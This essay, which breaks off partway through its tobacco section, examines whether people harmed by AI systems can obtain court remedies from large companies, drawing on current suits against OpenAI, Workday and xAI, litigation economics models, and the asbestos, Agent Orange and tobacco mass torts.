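# Can Communities Harmed by AI Obtain a Remedy from Large Companies in Court?

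## Who has been harmed, whom could they sue, and what would count as a remedy?

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to talk with customers, sort job applications, set prices and decide who receives a loan or a benefit. The same software handles every case, so a fault can harm thousands of people at once. They can complain to the company or a regulator, or bring a civil lawsuit, in which a court may order the company to pay them or to change what it does. Most lawsuits over AI have been in the United States, largely under laws that predate the technology.

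A civil court acts only when someone brings a case, and that person has to pay for it and prove it. How hard this is depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

### Three kinds of claimant

Some people suffer a serious individual injury. Focal News reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that by December 2026 a San Francisco judge was handling 33 suits against OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, including one from a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents some of the claimants, has sued over mental health harms as well as deaths. A bereaved family knows it has suffered a loss, and its claim may be worth enough to interest a lawyer. The main difficulty is linking the death to the chatbot.

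Other people lose little, or cannot see what they lost. If screening software ranks an applicant low, the applicant gets a rejection email or no reply, as most applicants do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US suit over hiring software, more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim. Workday argues that for the great majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored or ranked them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Whether or not Workday is right, applicants could not have learned from a rejection email whether the software had scored them. The loss is also hard to value, since it might be a job or only a slim chance of an interview. Such harm is called *diffuse harm* because it falls on many unorganised people, who are often unaware of it and often lose little each.

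People who never used an AI product may also be harmed. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over gas turbines that the AI company xAI runs in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre in nearby Memphis, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The plant can emit nitrogen oxides, fine particles and formaldehyde, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, whose lawyers are on the NAACP's side. Neighbours have an advantage over customers because they never accepted terms of service, which often require users to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. But asthma has many causes, so a resident who falls ill may struggle to show that the turbines were to blame.

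### Whom to sue

The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI model or system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it on or for other people. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT to the public. Hiring usually involves more parties. One company may train the underlying model, a vendor may build it into a recruitment product, and an employer may buy that product, choose its settings and apply it to applicants. The employer is then a user organisation, standing between the vendor and the applicants. It is also the deployer, even if nobody on its staff knows how the product ranks applicants.

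Each party in such a chain can plausibly shift responsibility to the others. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer switches on and configures the features. An employer can reply that it relied on the vendor and never saw how the software worked. The company that trained the model can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool and had no part in hiring. A company can also point to a regulator. xAI argued that it had relied on Mississippi's environmental agency, which, as Stan notes, had told the company that its turbines would be exempt from air permits.

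These arguments do not defeat a claim by themselves. US courts can hold several parties responsible for one injury, and claimants often sue more than one. They must then prove what each defendant did, against separate legal teams, usually without having seen any of the defendants' internal documents. Someone rejected by a hundred employers faces a choice between suing one vendor, whose role in each rejection is disputable, and suing a hundred employers, each of which did only a small harm.

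### What the claimant has to prove

Most injury suits rest on tort law. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property.

*Negligence* is the failure to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injury. A claimant has to show that the defendant was careless and that the injury would not have happened otherwise. As the legal publication Lawfare explains, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a neighbour or passer-by who has no contract with the company can sue as well as a customer.

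*Strict product liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant generally has to show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) that the defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the accompanying information. The families suing OpenAI can therefore challenge ChatGPT's design without having to show how carefully anyone worked on it. Focal News reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would put the claims outside strict product liability.

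Neither theory is much use to a rejected job applicant. Courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses than over bodily injury or damaged property, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should widen negligence to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Because this is a proposal to change the law, it suggests that negligence does not yet reliably cover those injuries.

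Job applicants turn to discrimination statutes instead. In a *disparate impact* claim, the claimant shows that a practice had unequal effects on a protected group and does not have to prove intent. An older applicant can argue that a screening tool rejected people over 40 at a markedly higher rate, and the employer may then have to justify using it.

The NAACP also relies on a statute, the Clean Air Act. The Act contains a *private right of action*, a provision that lets individuals, and not only officials, sue over a breach. The central issue is whether the operator complied with the Act. The NAACP therefore does not have to prove that the turbines caused any particular person's asthma, but the suit does not compensate anyone for asthma either.

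### How a suit proceeds and who pays for it

If a suit survives the defendant's first attempts to have it dismissed, it normally moves to *discovery*, the pretrial stage when each side can make the other hand over evidence. Discovery matters more than usual in AI cases because the company tends to hold the logs, test results and records of how it set up the system. Many suits then end in a *settlement*, an agreement to drop the case, typically for money and without admission of fault.

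Few individuals can pay a lawyer by the hour for the whole of such a lawsuit. Under a *contingency fee*, the lawyer takes a share of whatever the client recovers, often about a third, and gets nothing if the case fails. The lawyer is in effect investing in the claim. A wrongful death case may be a sensible investment, but a $2,000 loss that would take $50,000 of expert work to prove is not, however good the evidence turns out to be. Lawyers call a claim that costs more to bring than it can be expected to recover a *negative-value claim*.

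Claimants can spread the cost by joining together, and US procedure gives them several ways to do it:

- In a *class action*, a few named plaintiffs represent everyone with the same claim, and the result usually binds all who do not opt out.
- A *collective action*, which exists in US employment law, binds only the people who opt in. The 15,000 in the Workday case did so.
- In a *coordinated proceeding* the suits remain separate, but one judge manages the pretrial work they have in common. The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco follow this pattern.

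When harm is diffuse, it matters a lot whether people have to opt out of a lawsuit or opt in. A class action can include people who have never heard of it, because they are members unless they opt out, but a collective action covers only those who opt in.

### From injury to payment

Most harms never reach a lawyer. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) described three steps by which a dispute begins. People realise that an experience has harmed them (*naming*), hold a particular person or organisation at fault (*blaming*), and ask that party for a remedy (*claiming*). In their example, shipyard workers expected to have trouble breathing after ten years of installing asbestos insulation, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they stopped taking this for granted. A worker then still had to blame the employer or the manufacturer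 and ask for a remedy.

Felstiner and colleagues wrote that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most of the rest drop out early. The studies they cited for the small fraction date from 1977, and at least one was about consumers' complaints over purchases, so they support the general pattern better than any estimate for AI. Kritzer, a scholar of litigation, later extended the idea to lawsuits, describing them as a series of stages with a barrier before each.

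There are thus six steps from an injury to a payment. Suppose a system harms 10,000 people and, to use an invented figure, 60 per cent of those who reach each step get past it.

| Step | What has to happen | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The person realises that they have suffered a harm | 6,000 |
| Attributing | They connect it with a particular organisation | 3,600 |
| Claiming | They ask for a remedy, alone or through a lawyer | 2,160 |
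| Proving | They obtain evidence of what happened and why | 1,296 |
| Winning | A court rules for them, or the company settles | 778 |
| Collecting | The money reaches them | 467 |

Fewer than 5 in 100 harmed people are paid, even though more than half of those who reach each step get past it. If every loss were the same size and every payment covered the full loss, the company would pay less than 5 per cent of the cost of the harm.

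The number of people who receive money can't exceed the number who get through the weakest step. Raising the success rate at the winning stage from 60 to 90 per cent increases the number who receive money from 467 to 700. If that rate stays at 60 per cent but only 10 per cent of people notice the harm, the total drops to 78, and no improvement at later stages could lift it above 1,000. Fee waivers, small claims courts and legal aid all help people who already know that they have a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that such reforms could widen the gap between those people and everyone who never got that far.

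Claimants face obstacles at different stages. The Lebanese father suspected at once that something was wrong, but he had difficulty attributing the harm. The family told Focal News that investigators then left them without information for three months, and he found American lawyers only later. Job applicants are more likely not to notice the harm, and they have limited time to act. US employment law ordinarily allows 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a discrimination charge with the federal agency. Public bodies can be just as opaque. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it in October 2018 from a paper by university researchers.

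Outsiders can sometimes detect a harm that its victims have missed. Felstiner and colleagues imagined a population in which radiation will give 30 per cent of people cancer, but only 10 per cent know that they are sick. An outsider who knew both figures could infer that some injuries had gone unnoticed, even without knowing who was injured. Hiring records would support the same kind of inference if someone outside the company could obtain them. A class action also lets a handful of people notice the harm, attribute it and bring a claim on behalf of everyone else, so the table is too pessimistic wherever a court allows one.

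### What a remedy can be

The usual remedy is money, which courts call *damages* when it compensates for a loss. Money works well for losses such as medical bills or lost wages, but it compensates poorly for the death of a child.

A court can also issue an *injunction*, which orders a company to change its conduct, for example by altering how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis or by fitting pollution controls. An injunction protects people the system has not yet harmed but does not compensate those already harmed. Stan reports that the NAACP wants pollution controls and civil penalties from xAI. Penalties under the Clean Air Act go mainly to the federal Treasury, so the residents could win both and receive no money.

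Sometimes the most useful remedy is to correct a single decision, for example by having a person reread the application or having the agency restore the benefit. This can be quicker than damages and worth more to the person harmed, but it doesn't change how the system handles later applications.

People tend to forget that public disclosure is a remedy. Other victims can learn from internal documents released at a trial that they were harmed, and by whom, which gets them past two of the six steps. But in a confidential settlement, the company pays the family, keeps the documents private, and need not change the product.

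What claimants ask for depends partly on what they can get. At the start of the twentieth century, American workers demanded much safer workplaces and accepted a system of compensation payments only because employers would not give way, according to a note in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. However, it is difficult to document how courts and the media shape people's wishes in this way, according to the same note. Contingency fees also favor claims for money over demands for changes such as a safer chatbot, because the lawyer is paid a share of the settlement, which can be a third. The Clean Air Act and the main federal discrimination statutes partly offset this by letting a court order a losing defendant to pay the claimants' legal fees.

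## Why does one defendant outspend many separate plaintiffs?

A company that uses one system on thousands of people can expect to face the same accusation many times, while each person will probably make it only once. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) argues that a court can treat both sides impartially and still favour the party that goes to court repeatedly.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

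Galanter called a party that litigates often a *repeat player* and one that does so rarely a *one-shotter*. A typical repeat player, such as an insurer or a lender, has many similar cases, little at stake in any one of them, and enough money to plan for the long run. A one-shotter, such as someone hurt in a car crash, may have a lot at stake relative to their means. Other one-shotters have claims too small to be worth enforcing.

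Galanter listed nine advantages, some of which overlap. A repeat player

- knows what disputes to expect, and can write the contract and keep records with them in mind
- has specialists to hand and pays little to start work on each new case
- gets to know the court's staff
- has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats in bargaining believable
- can risk a heavy loss in one case for a better result over the whole series
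- lobbies for favourable rules, and can tell which rules will change anything in practice
- settles the cases likely to produce a bad ruling and fights the ones likely to produce a good one
- can afford to make sure that favourable rules take effect.

Terms of service that send chatbot users to private arbitration are an example of the first advantage. Choosing which cases to fight is probably the most powerful advantage, because it can change the law even if no judge is biased. Galanter's example comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of American car dealers who sued manufacturers under a statute requiring good faith. A manufacturer could sensibly put $40,000 of lawyers' time into a case it could have settled for $10,000, since the ruling would guide its conduct for years. Manufacturers settled the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fought the rest. The dealers mostly wanted money,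 so they accepted the settlements, which left the courts to decide a run of cases that suited the manufacturers.

AI developers can use the same tactic while it remains unclear how far US courts will treat a chatbot as a product. A developer facing dozens of suits has good reason to settle the ones most likely to produce a ruling that a chatbot is a product.

Later research mostly agrees with Galanter about who wins. Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, described individuals' poor results against organisations and governments as one of the most stable findings in the field. Farole (1999), in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, reports that governments usually do best, followed by businesses and then individuals. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, cites a study of US federal appeals courts between 1925 and 1988 in which the federal government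 won 51.3 per cent of the appeals it brought, state and local governments 45.5 per cent, businesses 30.8 per cent and individuals 26.1 per cent.

Lempert doubted that such figures show an effect of repeat play. Government lawyers may appeal only their strongest cases, and businesses were less than five percentage points ahead of individuals. Repeat players also tend to be richer, as *'To Have and Have Not'* found from historical court records that included litigants' wealth. Separating the two effects would require comparing rich parties that litigate often with rich parties that don't. Lempert knew of only one study in the 1999 collection that came close, on Russian businesses, and it found no consistent effect. Defendants with criminal records are also repeat players, yet they do worse before juries than people on trial for the first time. The studies show fairly well that organisations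 tend to beat individuals, but not that practice is the reason.

### Two suits over the same question

The defendant can also reuse its work across suits, whatever its wealth or experience. If two people sue a company and both suits depend on the same question, such as whether a chatbot's design is defective, the company can use the same expert report and legal research in both, while each plaintiff pays for their own. Rosenberg (2000) writes in *Mass Tort Class Actions* that the defendant already litigates as if it had a class action of its own.

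*Incentives to Invest in Litigation and the Superiority of the Class Action* (Rosenberg and Spier, 2014) models this idea mathematically. A plaintiff who spends *c* against a defendant who spends *d* wins with probability *c*/(*c* + *d*), which is the plaintiff's share of the total spending. A plaintiff who wins receives damages of *x*. Both sides choose their budgets at the same time and correctly anticipate each other's choice. They care only about the average financial result, so each spends until another dollar would gain or save less than a dollar on average.

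Rosenberg and Spier begin with two people who each sue the same company for damages of 180. The suits concern unrelated matters, so no work carries over from one to the other. The company and the plaintiff each spend 45 on each case, which gives the plaintiff an even chance of winning. Neither side gains by spending more. A plaintiff who spent 46 would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 50.55 per cent, which is worth 0.99, less than the extra dollar spent. Across both suits, the company can expect to pay 180 in damages.

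Now suppose both suits depend on the same question. Each dollar of defence lowers the company's chance of losing each suit, so defence is worth more to it, and it spends 80. Each plaintiff's best reply is to spend 40, which gives a 40/120, or one in three, chance of winning. Expected damages fall from 180 to 120, although the company has harmed the same number of people by the same amount. Together the plaintiffs spend as much as the company, but they pay for the same work twice, so each court hears a case that cost 40 against a defence that cost 80.

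Sharing their work would save the plaintiffs money but wouldn't make their case any stronger. Rosenberg and Spier tested this by letting each plaintiff copy the other's work for free. The plaintiffs then spend only 20 each, and their chance of winning is still one in three. Once 40 worth of work has been done, neither plaintiff has a reason to add to it, because another dollar would raise that plaintiff's own expected award by less than a dollar. It would also help the other plaintiff, but nobody pays them for that.

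In a class action, one lawyer sets a single budget for both claims. Each extra dollar the plaintiffs spend now applies to both claims, as the company's spending always did. Both sides then spend 90, so the odds are even again.

| Arrangement | Plaintiffs' total spending | Company's spending | Chance of winning | Each plaintiff's expected gain after costs | Company's expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
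| Two unrelated claims | 90 | 90 | 1/2 | 45 | 180 |
| Separate suits, same question | 80 | 80 | 1/3 | 20 | 120 |
| Separate suits, shared work | 40 | 80 | 1/3 | 40 | 120 |
| Class action | 90 | 90 | 1/2 | 45 | 180 |

In the model, making a losing company pay the plaintiffs' legal costs, as the Clean Air Act and the main discrimination statutes allow, lowers the plaintiffs' chance of winning but raises their expected gain. If each plaintiff in a separate suit can recover up to 40 in costs, the company has more to lose and raises its spending to 93. The plaintiffs' chance of winning falls from one in three to 30 per cent, but their expected gain rises from 20 to 26 because they no longer pay their own costs when they win. Doubling the damages doubles everyone's spending and leaves the chance of winning at one in three.

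### What happens as more people sue

The imbalance grows with the number of people harmed. If *N* people sue separately and do not share work, each plaintiff chooses *c* to make *xc*/(*c* + *d*) − *c* as large as possible. The company chooses *d* to make its total cost, *Nxc*/(*c* + *d*) + *d*, as small as possible. Each side stops where one more dollar brings back exactly one dollar:

- for each plaintiff, *dx*/(*c* + *d*)² = 1
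- for the company, *Ncx*/(*c* + *d*)² = 1.

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so *d* = *Nc*, which means the company spends *N* times as much as any one plaintiff. A plaintiff's chance of winning is therefore 1/(1 + *N*). Substituting back gives *c* = *Nx*/(*N* + 1)² and *d* = *N*²*x*/(*N* + 1)², the solution Rosenberg and Spier report.

These formulas also imply that, however many people the company harms, it expects to pay less than twice the damages due to one of them, including its defence costs. Its expected damages are *Nx*/(*N* + 1), and its own spending brings the total to *xN*(2*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1)². For two plaintiffs this is 10*x*/9, or 200 when *x* is 180, which matches the appendix to the article. As *N* grows, the total approaches 2*x* but never reaches it.

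| People suing | Each plaintiff spends | Company spends | Chance of winning | Company's total cost, separate suits | Company's total cost, class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 135 | 135 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 33% | 200 | 270 |
| 10 | 15 | 149 | 9% | 312 | 1,350 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 176 | 1% | 355 | 13,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 180 | 0.1% | 359 | 135,000 |

When 100 people sue separately, the total harm is 18,000 and the company's expected cost is 355. Harming another 100 people would add less than 3 to that cost, so the company has very little financial reason to make the system safer. A class action would raise the cost of harming the first 100 people to 13,500.

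The plaintiffs do worse if the company can commit its budget before they choose theirs. By committing 180, the company can make any spending by a plaintiff suing alone unprofitable, so no plaintiff spends anything and the company pays no damages. Rosenberg and Spier give the asbestos and cigarette makers as the best-known examples of this strategy. The strategy fails against a class action. In the two-plaintiff example, a class would still spend about 76 against a defence of 180, and the company would have done better to spend 90.

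In the model, even a large claim can have negative value, meaning that it isn't worth the cost of bringing. Courts and commentators usually associate negative value with small claims. As Judge Richard Posner wrote, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". But if 100 people each have a claim worth $180,000 and sue separately without sharing work, each can expect to gain about $18 after paying lawyers and experts. That is less than the federal filing fee, which was $350 when Rosenberg and Spier wrote. A lone victim with the same claim could expect to gain $45,000.

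### How far to believe the model

The 1 per cent figure is almost certainly too low for real cases. In the model, spending rises in proportion to the stakes, but Rosenberg and Spier cite a study of federal civil cases in which a 1 per cent increase in the stakes went with only a 0.25 per cent increase in total spending. If a company with 100 times as much at stake as a single plaintiff followed that pattern, it would spend about three times as much as the plaintiff, who would win about one case in four. This calculation is rough because the study compared different cases, not one defendant's response to many claims. It suggests that the model is much more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size.

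The model also takes little account of the merits. Equal spending gives even odds, however good the case is. Rosenberg and Spier answer that 180 can stand for a claim already discounted for its quality, such as a 10 per cent chance of $1,800. Both sides then spend less on a weak claim, but it suffers the same disadvantage as a strong one. This is only a partial fix, because an internal email in which an engineer describes the fault might win the case for the plaintiff however much the defendant spends, and a hopeless claim stays hopeless even with a rich sponsor. The model fits best where the evidence is open to argument and expensive to assemble, as it is when a court must decide whether a ranking system kept someone from getting an interview or a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

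The side that is weaker at trial also gets less in a settlement. Most suits settle, but the basic model has no settlements, so Rosenberg and Spier add them by asking what each side would accept to avoid a trial. When two plaintiffs sue separately over a common question, each would accept anything above 20, the expected gain from going to court. The company would pay up to 100 per claim, its expected cost. If they settle at the midpoint, each plaintiff gets 60. In a class action, the same reasoning gives a range of 45 to 135 and a settlement of 90.

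The company also has a reason to settle with all the plaintiffs at once. Suppose it offers each of the two plaintiffs 21. If one accepts, the company loses its advantage because it has only one suit left to fight. The remaining claim is then worth 45, so the other plaintiff should hold out. The company does better with an offer that lapses unless both accept. In 2007 Merck, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, made this kind of offer to roughly 50,000 claimants. It would pay $4.85 billion in total, provided that at least 85 per cent of them agreed.

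### Lawyers with many clients

Rosenberg and Spier treat the plaintiff and the plaintiff's lawyer as one person. But a lawyer on a contingency fee of a third typically pays all the costs, so a claim worth 180 to the client is worth only 60 to the lawyer, who decides what to spend. With that change, the same equations show that even the class action is weaker, because its lawyer spends a third of what the company spends and wins one time in four. The two plaintiffs would still do worse with separate lawyers on the same terms, winning one time in seven. Rosenberg and Spier accept that class lawyers will usually spend less than would be best for the class, partly because courts tend to award them less than the market rate.

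A contingency-fee firm can close much of the gap, however, because a firm that represents many injured people is itself a repeat player. It can reuse an expert, remember what the company paid last time and turn down a low offer to protect its reputation. Galanter reported that people injured in car crashes recovered compensation more often if they had a lawyer, and that those with specialist lawyers did better than those with general practitioners. Epp found that one-shotters are at less of a disadvantage when they organise the way repeat players do, as campaigners for equal pay did.

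The equations depend on the number of separate budgets, not the number of people. Suppose that 100 people with equal claims hire four firms, and each firm prepares one case for all its clients. The company in effect faces four plaintiffs with large claims. If each firm spent as though it would keep the whole recovery, it would have a one in five chance of winning, compared with one in 101 for each of the 100 people acting alone. A single firm representing everyone would have the same even odds as a class action.

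In practice no firm signs up everyone. Finding clients costs money, which limits firms to claims with a high potential recovery, as Rosenberg and Spier point out. Firms also compete for clients, and each would like to benefit from the others' work without paying for it. The families suing OpenAI are in the best position, since a death is a large claim and some of the same lawyers act in several of the cases. Most rejected job applicants are in the worst position, because no firm can easily find them and few of their claims would justify the search.

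A firm with many clients can also have interests that differ from theirs. Galanter thought that lawyers who see each client only once tend to offer a standardised service, with little effort beyond the individual case. A group settlement is tempting because it pays the firm for every client at once, even if some of them would do better to wait. In class actions, critics worry about a "sweetheart" deal, in which the lawyer gets a good fee for agreeing to a low payment to the class. *Avoiding Duplicative Litigation of Similar Claims* (Rosenberg, 2002) quotes Rosenberg's earlier work with Bruce Hay, which held that critics have overstated this risk. Companies can supervise their lawyers more easily because they have in-house counsel and insurers to do it.

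### Does a loss bind the company next time?

When a company loses to one plaintiff, US courts can sometimes stop it from arguing the same point against the next, under a rule called *offensive collateral estoppel*. The Supreme Court approved the rule in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* in 1979. A plaintiff who was not involved in the first case may rely on its outcome if a final judgment there decided the same issue against the company. But according to Rosenberg, courts have generally refused to hold later plaintiffs to an earlier plaintiff's defeat, because those plaintiffs never had a chance to argue the case themselves.

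In theory, plaintiffs benefit when a company's loss in one trial also decides later ones. If two people each have a 50 per cent chance of winning $100 in separate trials, the company expects to pay $100 in total. If a loss in the first trial also decides the second, the expected total rises to $125, because the second plaintiff wins automatically if the first wins and still has a 50 per cent chance if the first loses.

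But the company knows that the first trial matters most. In Rosenberg and Spier's model, it can spend 180 on the first of 100 cases, discourage that plaintiff from spending anything, and leave the other 99 expecting the same treatment. It can also settle the first case before judgment, so that no ruling binds it in later ones. If it loses once after several wins, that loss probably won't bind it either, because the Supreme Court advised against using the rule where earlier judgments conflict. An early win over a badly prepared plaintiff therefore also protects the company against later plaintiffs, even though they are still free to sue.

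The earlier case must have decided the same issue, and AI companies can also argue that it didn't because they change their models often. A finding that one version of a chatbot was defective may not apply to the version another person used six months later.

### Do class actions force companies to settle weak claims?

A class action can let one jury decide a company's liability to thousands of people. The Supreme Court warned in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that this may frighten defendants into settling claims they would probably defeat. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of owing $1 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million, but a board that fears bankruptcy might pay $250 million to settle. Lawyers would then have an incentive to bring weak claims if the class was large enough.

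Galanter noticed the same pressure in 1974 and considered it a benefit. He wrote that a class action turns the repeat player into a one-shotter, with too much at stake to gamble. Whether this corrects the imbalance fairly depends on how strong the claims are. The model is of little use in judging that, because it assumes that nobody minds risk.

Hay and Rosenberg replied to the objection in 2000. According to Rosenberg and Spier's summary, they thought that the supposed pressure came from looking at the evidence selectively, and that courts could remove it anyway by sampling. Plaintiffs in a class action have an advantage because they share one budget, and they keep that advantage even if several juries hear the case. If 20 juries each decide the claims of a twentieth of the class, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding against the company, the company still expects to pay $100 million.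 But it has almost no risk of losing the whole $1 billion, and only about a 1 per cent chance of losing $300 million or more.

That answers the worry about a single unlucky verdict, as long as the juries reach their decisions independently.

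## What did the asbestos, Agent Orange and tobacco suits deliver to the injured?

In Rosenberg and Spier's model, a company that injures thousands of people pays very little if they sue separately. Yet American companies have paid tens of billions of dollars over asbestos, and in 1998 cigarette makers agreed to pay more than $200 billion. Both disputes were *mass torts*, in which many people bring individual injury claims over the same product or conduct. The dispute over Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, was also a mass tort, but the herbicide's makers paid far less. In all three disputes, injured people waited many years for money, and most of what the asbestos and tobacco companies spent did not go to them.

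### Asbestos and the rise of strict liability

Clarence Borel began installing insulation in 1936 and worked mostly in Texas. He knew the asbestos dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs, according to *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the ruling in his case by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in January 1969. He sued eleven manufacturers that October and died before the trial.

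The jury found that four of the six manufacturers still in the case had been negligent, but that Borel had been careless too, which at that time defeated a negligence claim in Texas. His widow still won, because the jury held all six strictly liable for selling a dangerous product without an adequate warning, and his carelessness was no defence to strict liability. The damages were $79,436. Four other companies had already settled for about $20,900, and she could collect the rest from any of the six. The court thought it practically impossible to prove whose dust had made him ill, and did not require her to do so.

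Strict liability was then only about ten years old. In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a product could usually sue only whoever had sold it to them, because the seller's duty came from the contract. After a New York ruling against Buick in 1916, courts increasingly let injured users sue the manufacturer for negligence, but users still had to prove what had gone wrong in a factory they had never seen. The California Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 1963 by adopting strict liability, and other states followed.

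Justice Roger Traynor had given the main reasons in 1944, in a case about a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against them, which the public can't do, and that an injury may ruin the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against the cost and spread it over everyone who buys the product. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the aim as placing the cost of injury on product makers.

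Strict liability has limits that matter for AI. The Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge and expected them to test their products, but required warnings only about dangers they could have foreseen. The California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) likewise allowed an asbestos company to argue that nobody could have known of the risk at the time. In 2012 the same court refused to hold pump and valve makers liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had made. A company that supplies one component of a hiring product could try to argue that it, too, isn't liable for other companies' components.

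Even after Borel's case, few lawyers would take asbestos claims. Each claim needed scientific evidence that asbestos causes disease and proof that a particular company's product had injured the worker, according to RAND, a research organisation that has studied the litigation since the early 1980s. Many state courts also started the time limit for suing at the first exposure, so claims expired long before workers felt ill. Legislatures later moved the start to when workers knew, or should have known, of their injury.

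Internal documents helped a great deal. In the first successful suits, lawyers showed that several major asbestos manufacturers had known of the dangers as early as the 1930s and had hidden them from their employees. The companies replied that this was irrelevant to installers, who worked for other firms, so the lawyers looked for evidence that the companies had also known of the danger to installers.

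By the mid-1980s, law firms near shipyards and petrochemical plants had found a cheaper way to bring asbestos claims. They screened workers at or near their workplaces, filed hundreds of claims together and negotiated over the whole group. Defendants often agreed to pay weak claims along with strong ones because this saved legal costs and limited the risk of a huge verdict. RAND found that ten firms filed a quarter of the annual claims against major defendants in 1985 and three-quarters in 1995. Hundreds of thousands of people had sued, but the companies were mostly facing a few law firms with large budgets.

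About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a summary of RAND's research. Companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion. About $21 billion went to defence costs, $19 billion to the claimants' lawyers and other costs, and $30 billion, or 42 cents in the dollar, to the claimants. RAND found no research comparing the payments with the claimants' losses, so it is unclear how much of the harm the $30 billion covered.

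### Agent Orange and the problem of proof

The Vietnam veterans had a class action, which in the model restores even odds, but their evidence was much weaker. US forces sprayed herbicides from 1962 to 1971, and a veteran named Paul Reutershan brought the first suit in 1978. The Second Circuit's *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (1987) describes the problems with the veterans' case. The illnesses at issue, such as cancer and heart disease, were common, and studies had found no higher rates of them among Vietnam veterans than in other groups. The military had also mixed several companies' herbicide in identical barrels, so nobody could tell whose product had reached a given veteran. And the companies could argue that they had only made what the government ordered, which is known as the *military contractor defence*.

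The veterans' side nearly ran out of money as well. The original lawyers withdrew for financial reasons, and a committee of nine took over. Six of them advanced funds under an agreement that each would get back three times the amount from any fee the court awarded, before anyone was paid for legal work. The appeals court struck down the agreement because it gave those six a reason to accept a modest settlement, which would triple their money, rather than risk losing it at trial.

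The companies sued over Agent Orange settled for $180 million in 1984, just before trial. Multinational Monitor's *The Agent Orange Trials* (1991), a hostile account, describes Judge Jack Weinstein telling the veterans' lawyers that their evidence was weak, that a trial might bankrupt them and that they might be personally liable if they refused to settle. The settlement came to $750 for each of the 240,000 claimants. The Second Circuit called it a payment of nuisance value.

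However, veterans who had opted out of the class got nothing. Weinstein dismissed their suits because they could not prove what had caused their illnesses and because of the contractor defence. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on the second ground. So $180 million may well have been more than the claims were worth at trial. The companies paid because a sympathetic jury could have awarded billions. The case is fair evidence for the concern that class actions frighten companies into settling weak claims.

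Weinstein then distributed the money without requiring veterans to prove causation. They qualified if they had served in a sprayed area and were totally disabled by something other than an injury. The maximum payment was $12,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Agent Orange Settlement Fund* reports that about 52,000 of 105,000 applicants received an average of $3,800 each. Another $74 million went to organisations serving veterans. The department dates the first payments to 1988, but the Social Security Administration's *Agent Orange Settlement Payments* (2004) dates them to March 1989.

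In 1991, Congress gave the veterans another route to compensation through the Agent Orange Act, which required the government to presume that certain diseases came from military service. Veterans who had served in Vietnam and had one of these diseases did not need to prove the link individually. The list had 15 conditions by 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Exposed to Agent Orange*. Disability compensation is normally a continuing monthly payment, so for many veterans it was probably worth far more than the settlement.

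### Tobacco and the money that went to the states

A smoker first sued a cigarette company in 1954, and for more than 40 years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a review of tobacco control. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* reports that nearly 150 suits ended in the 1950s and 1960s, but only 10 or 15 produced a verdict or judicial decision. Plaintiffs gave up most of the others.

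In a 1988 memo, J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, wrote that the company had won not by spending all its own money but "by making that other son of a bitch spend all his". Guardino and Daynard's *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct* presents the memo as part of a wider policy of refusing to settle and making each suit ruinously expensive. Guardino and Daynard are campaigning for higher damages against the industry, but the memo is still unusually direct evidence that a defendant used spending as a deterrent. The companies also had a good argument on the merits, which was that smokers had known the risks and chosen to smoke.

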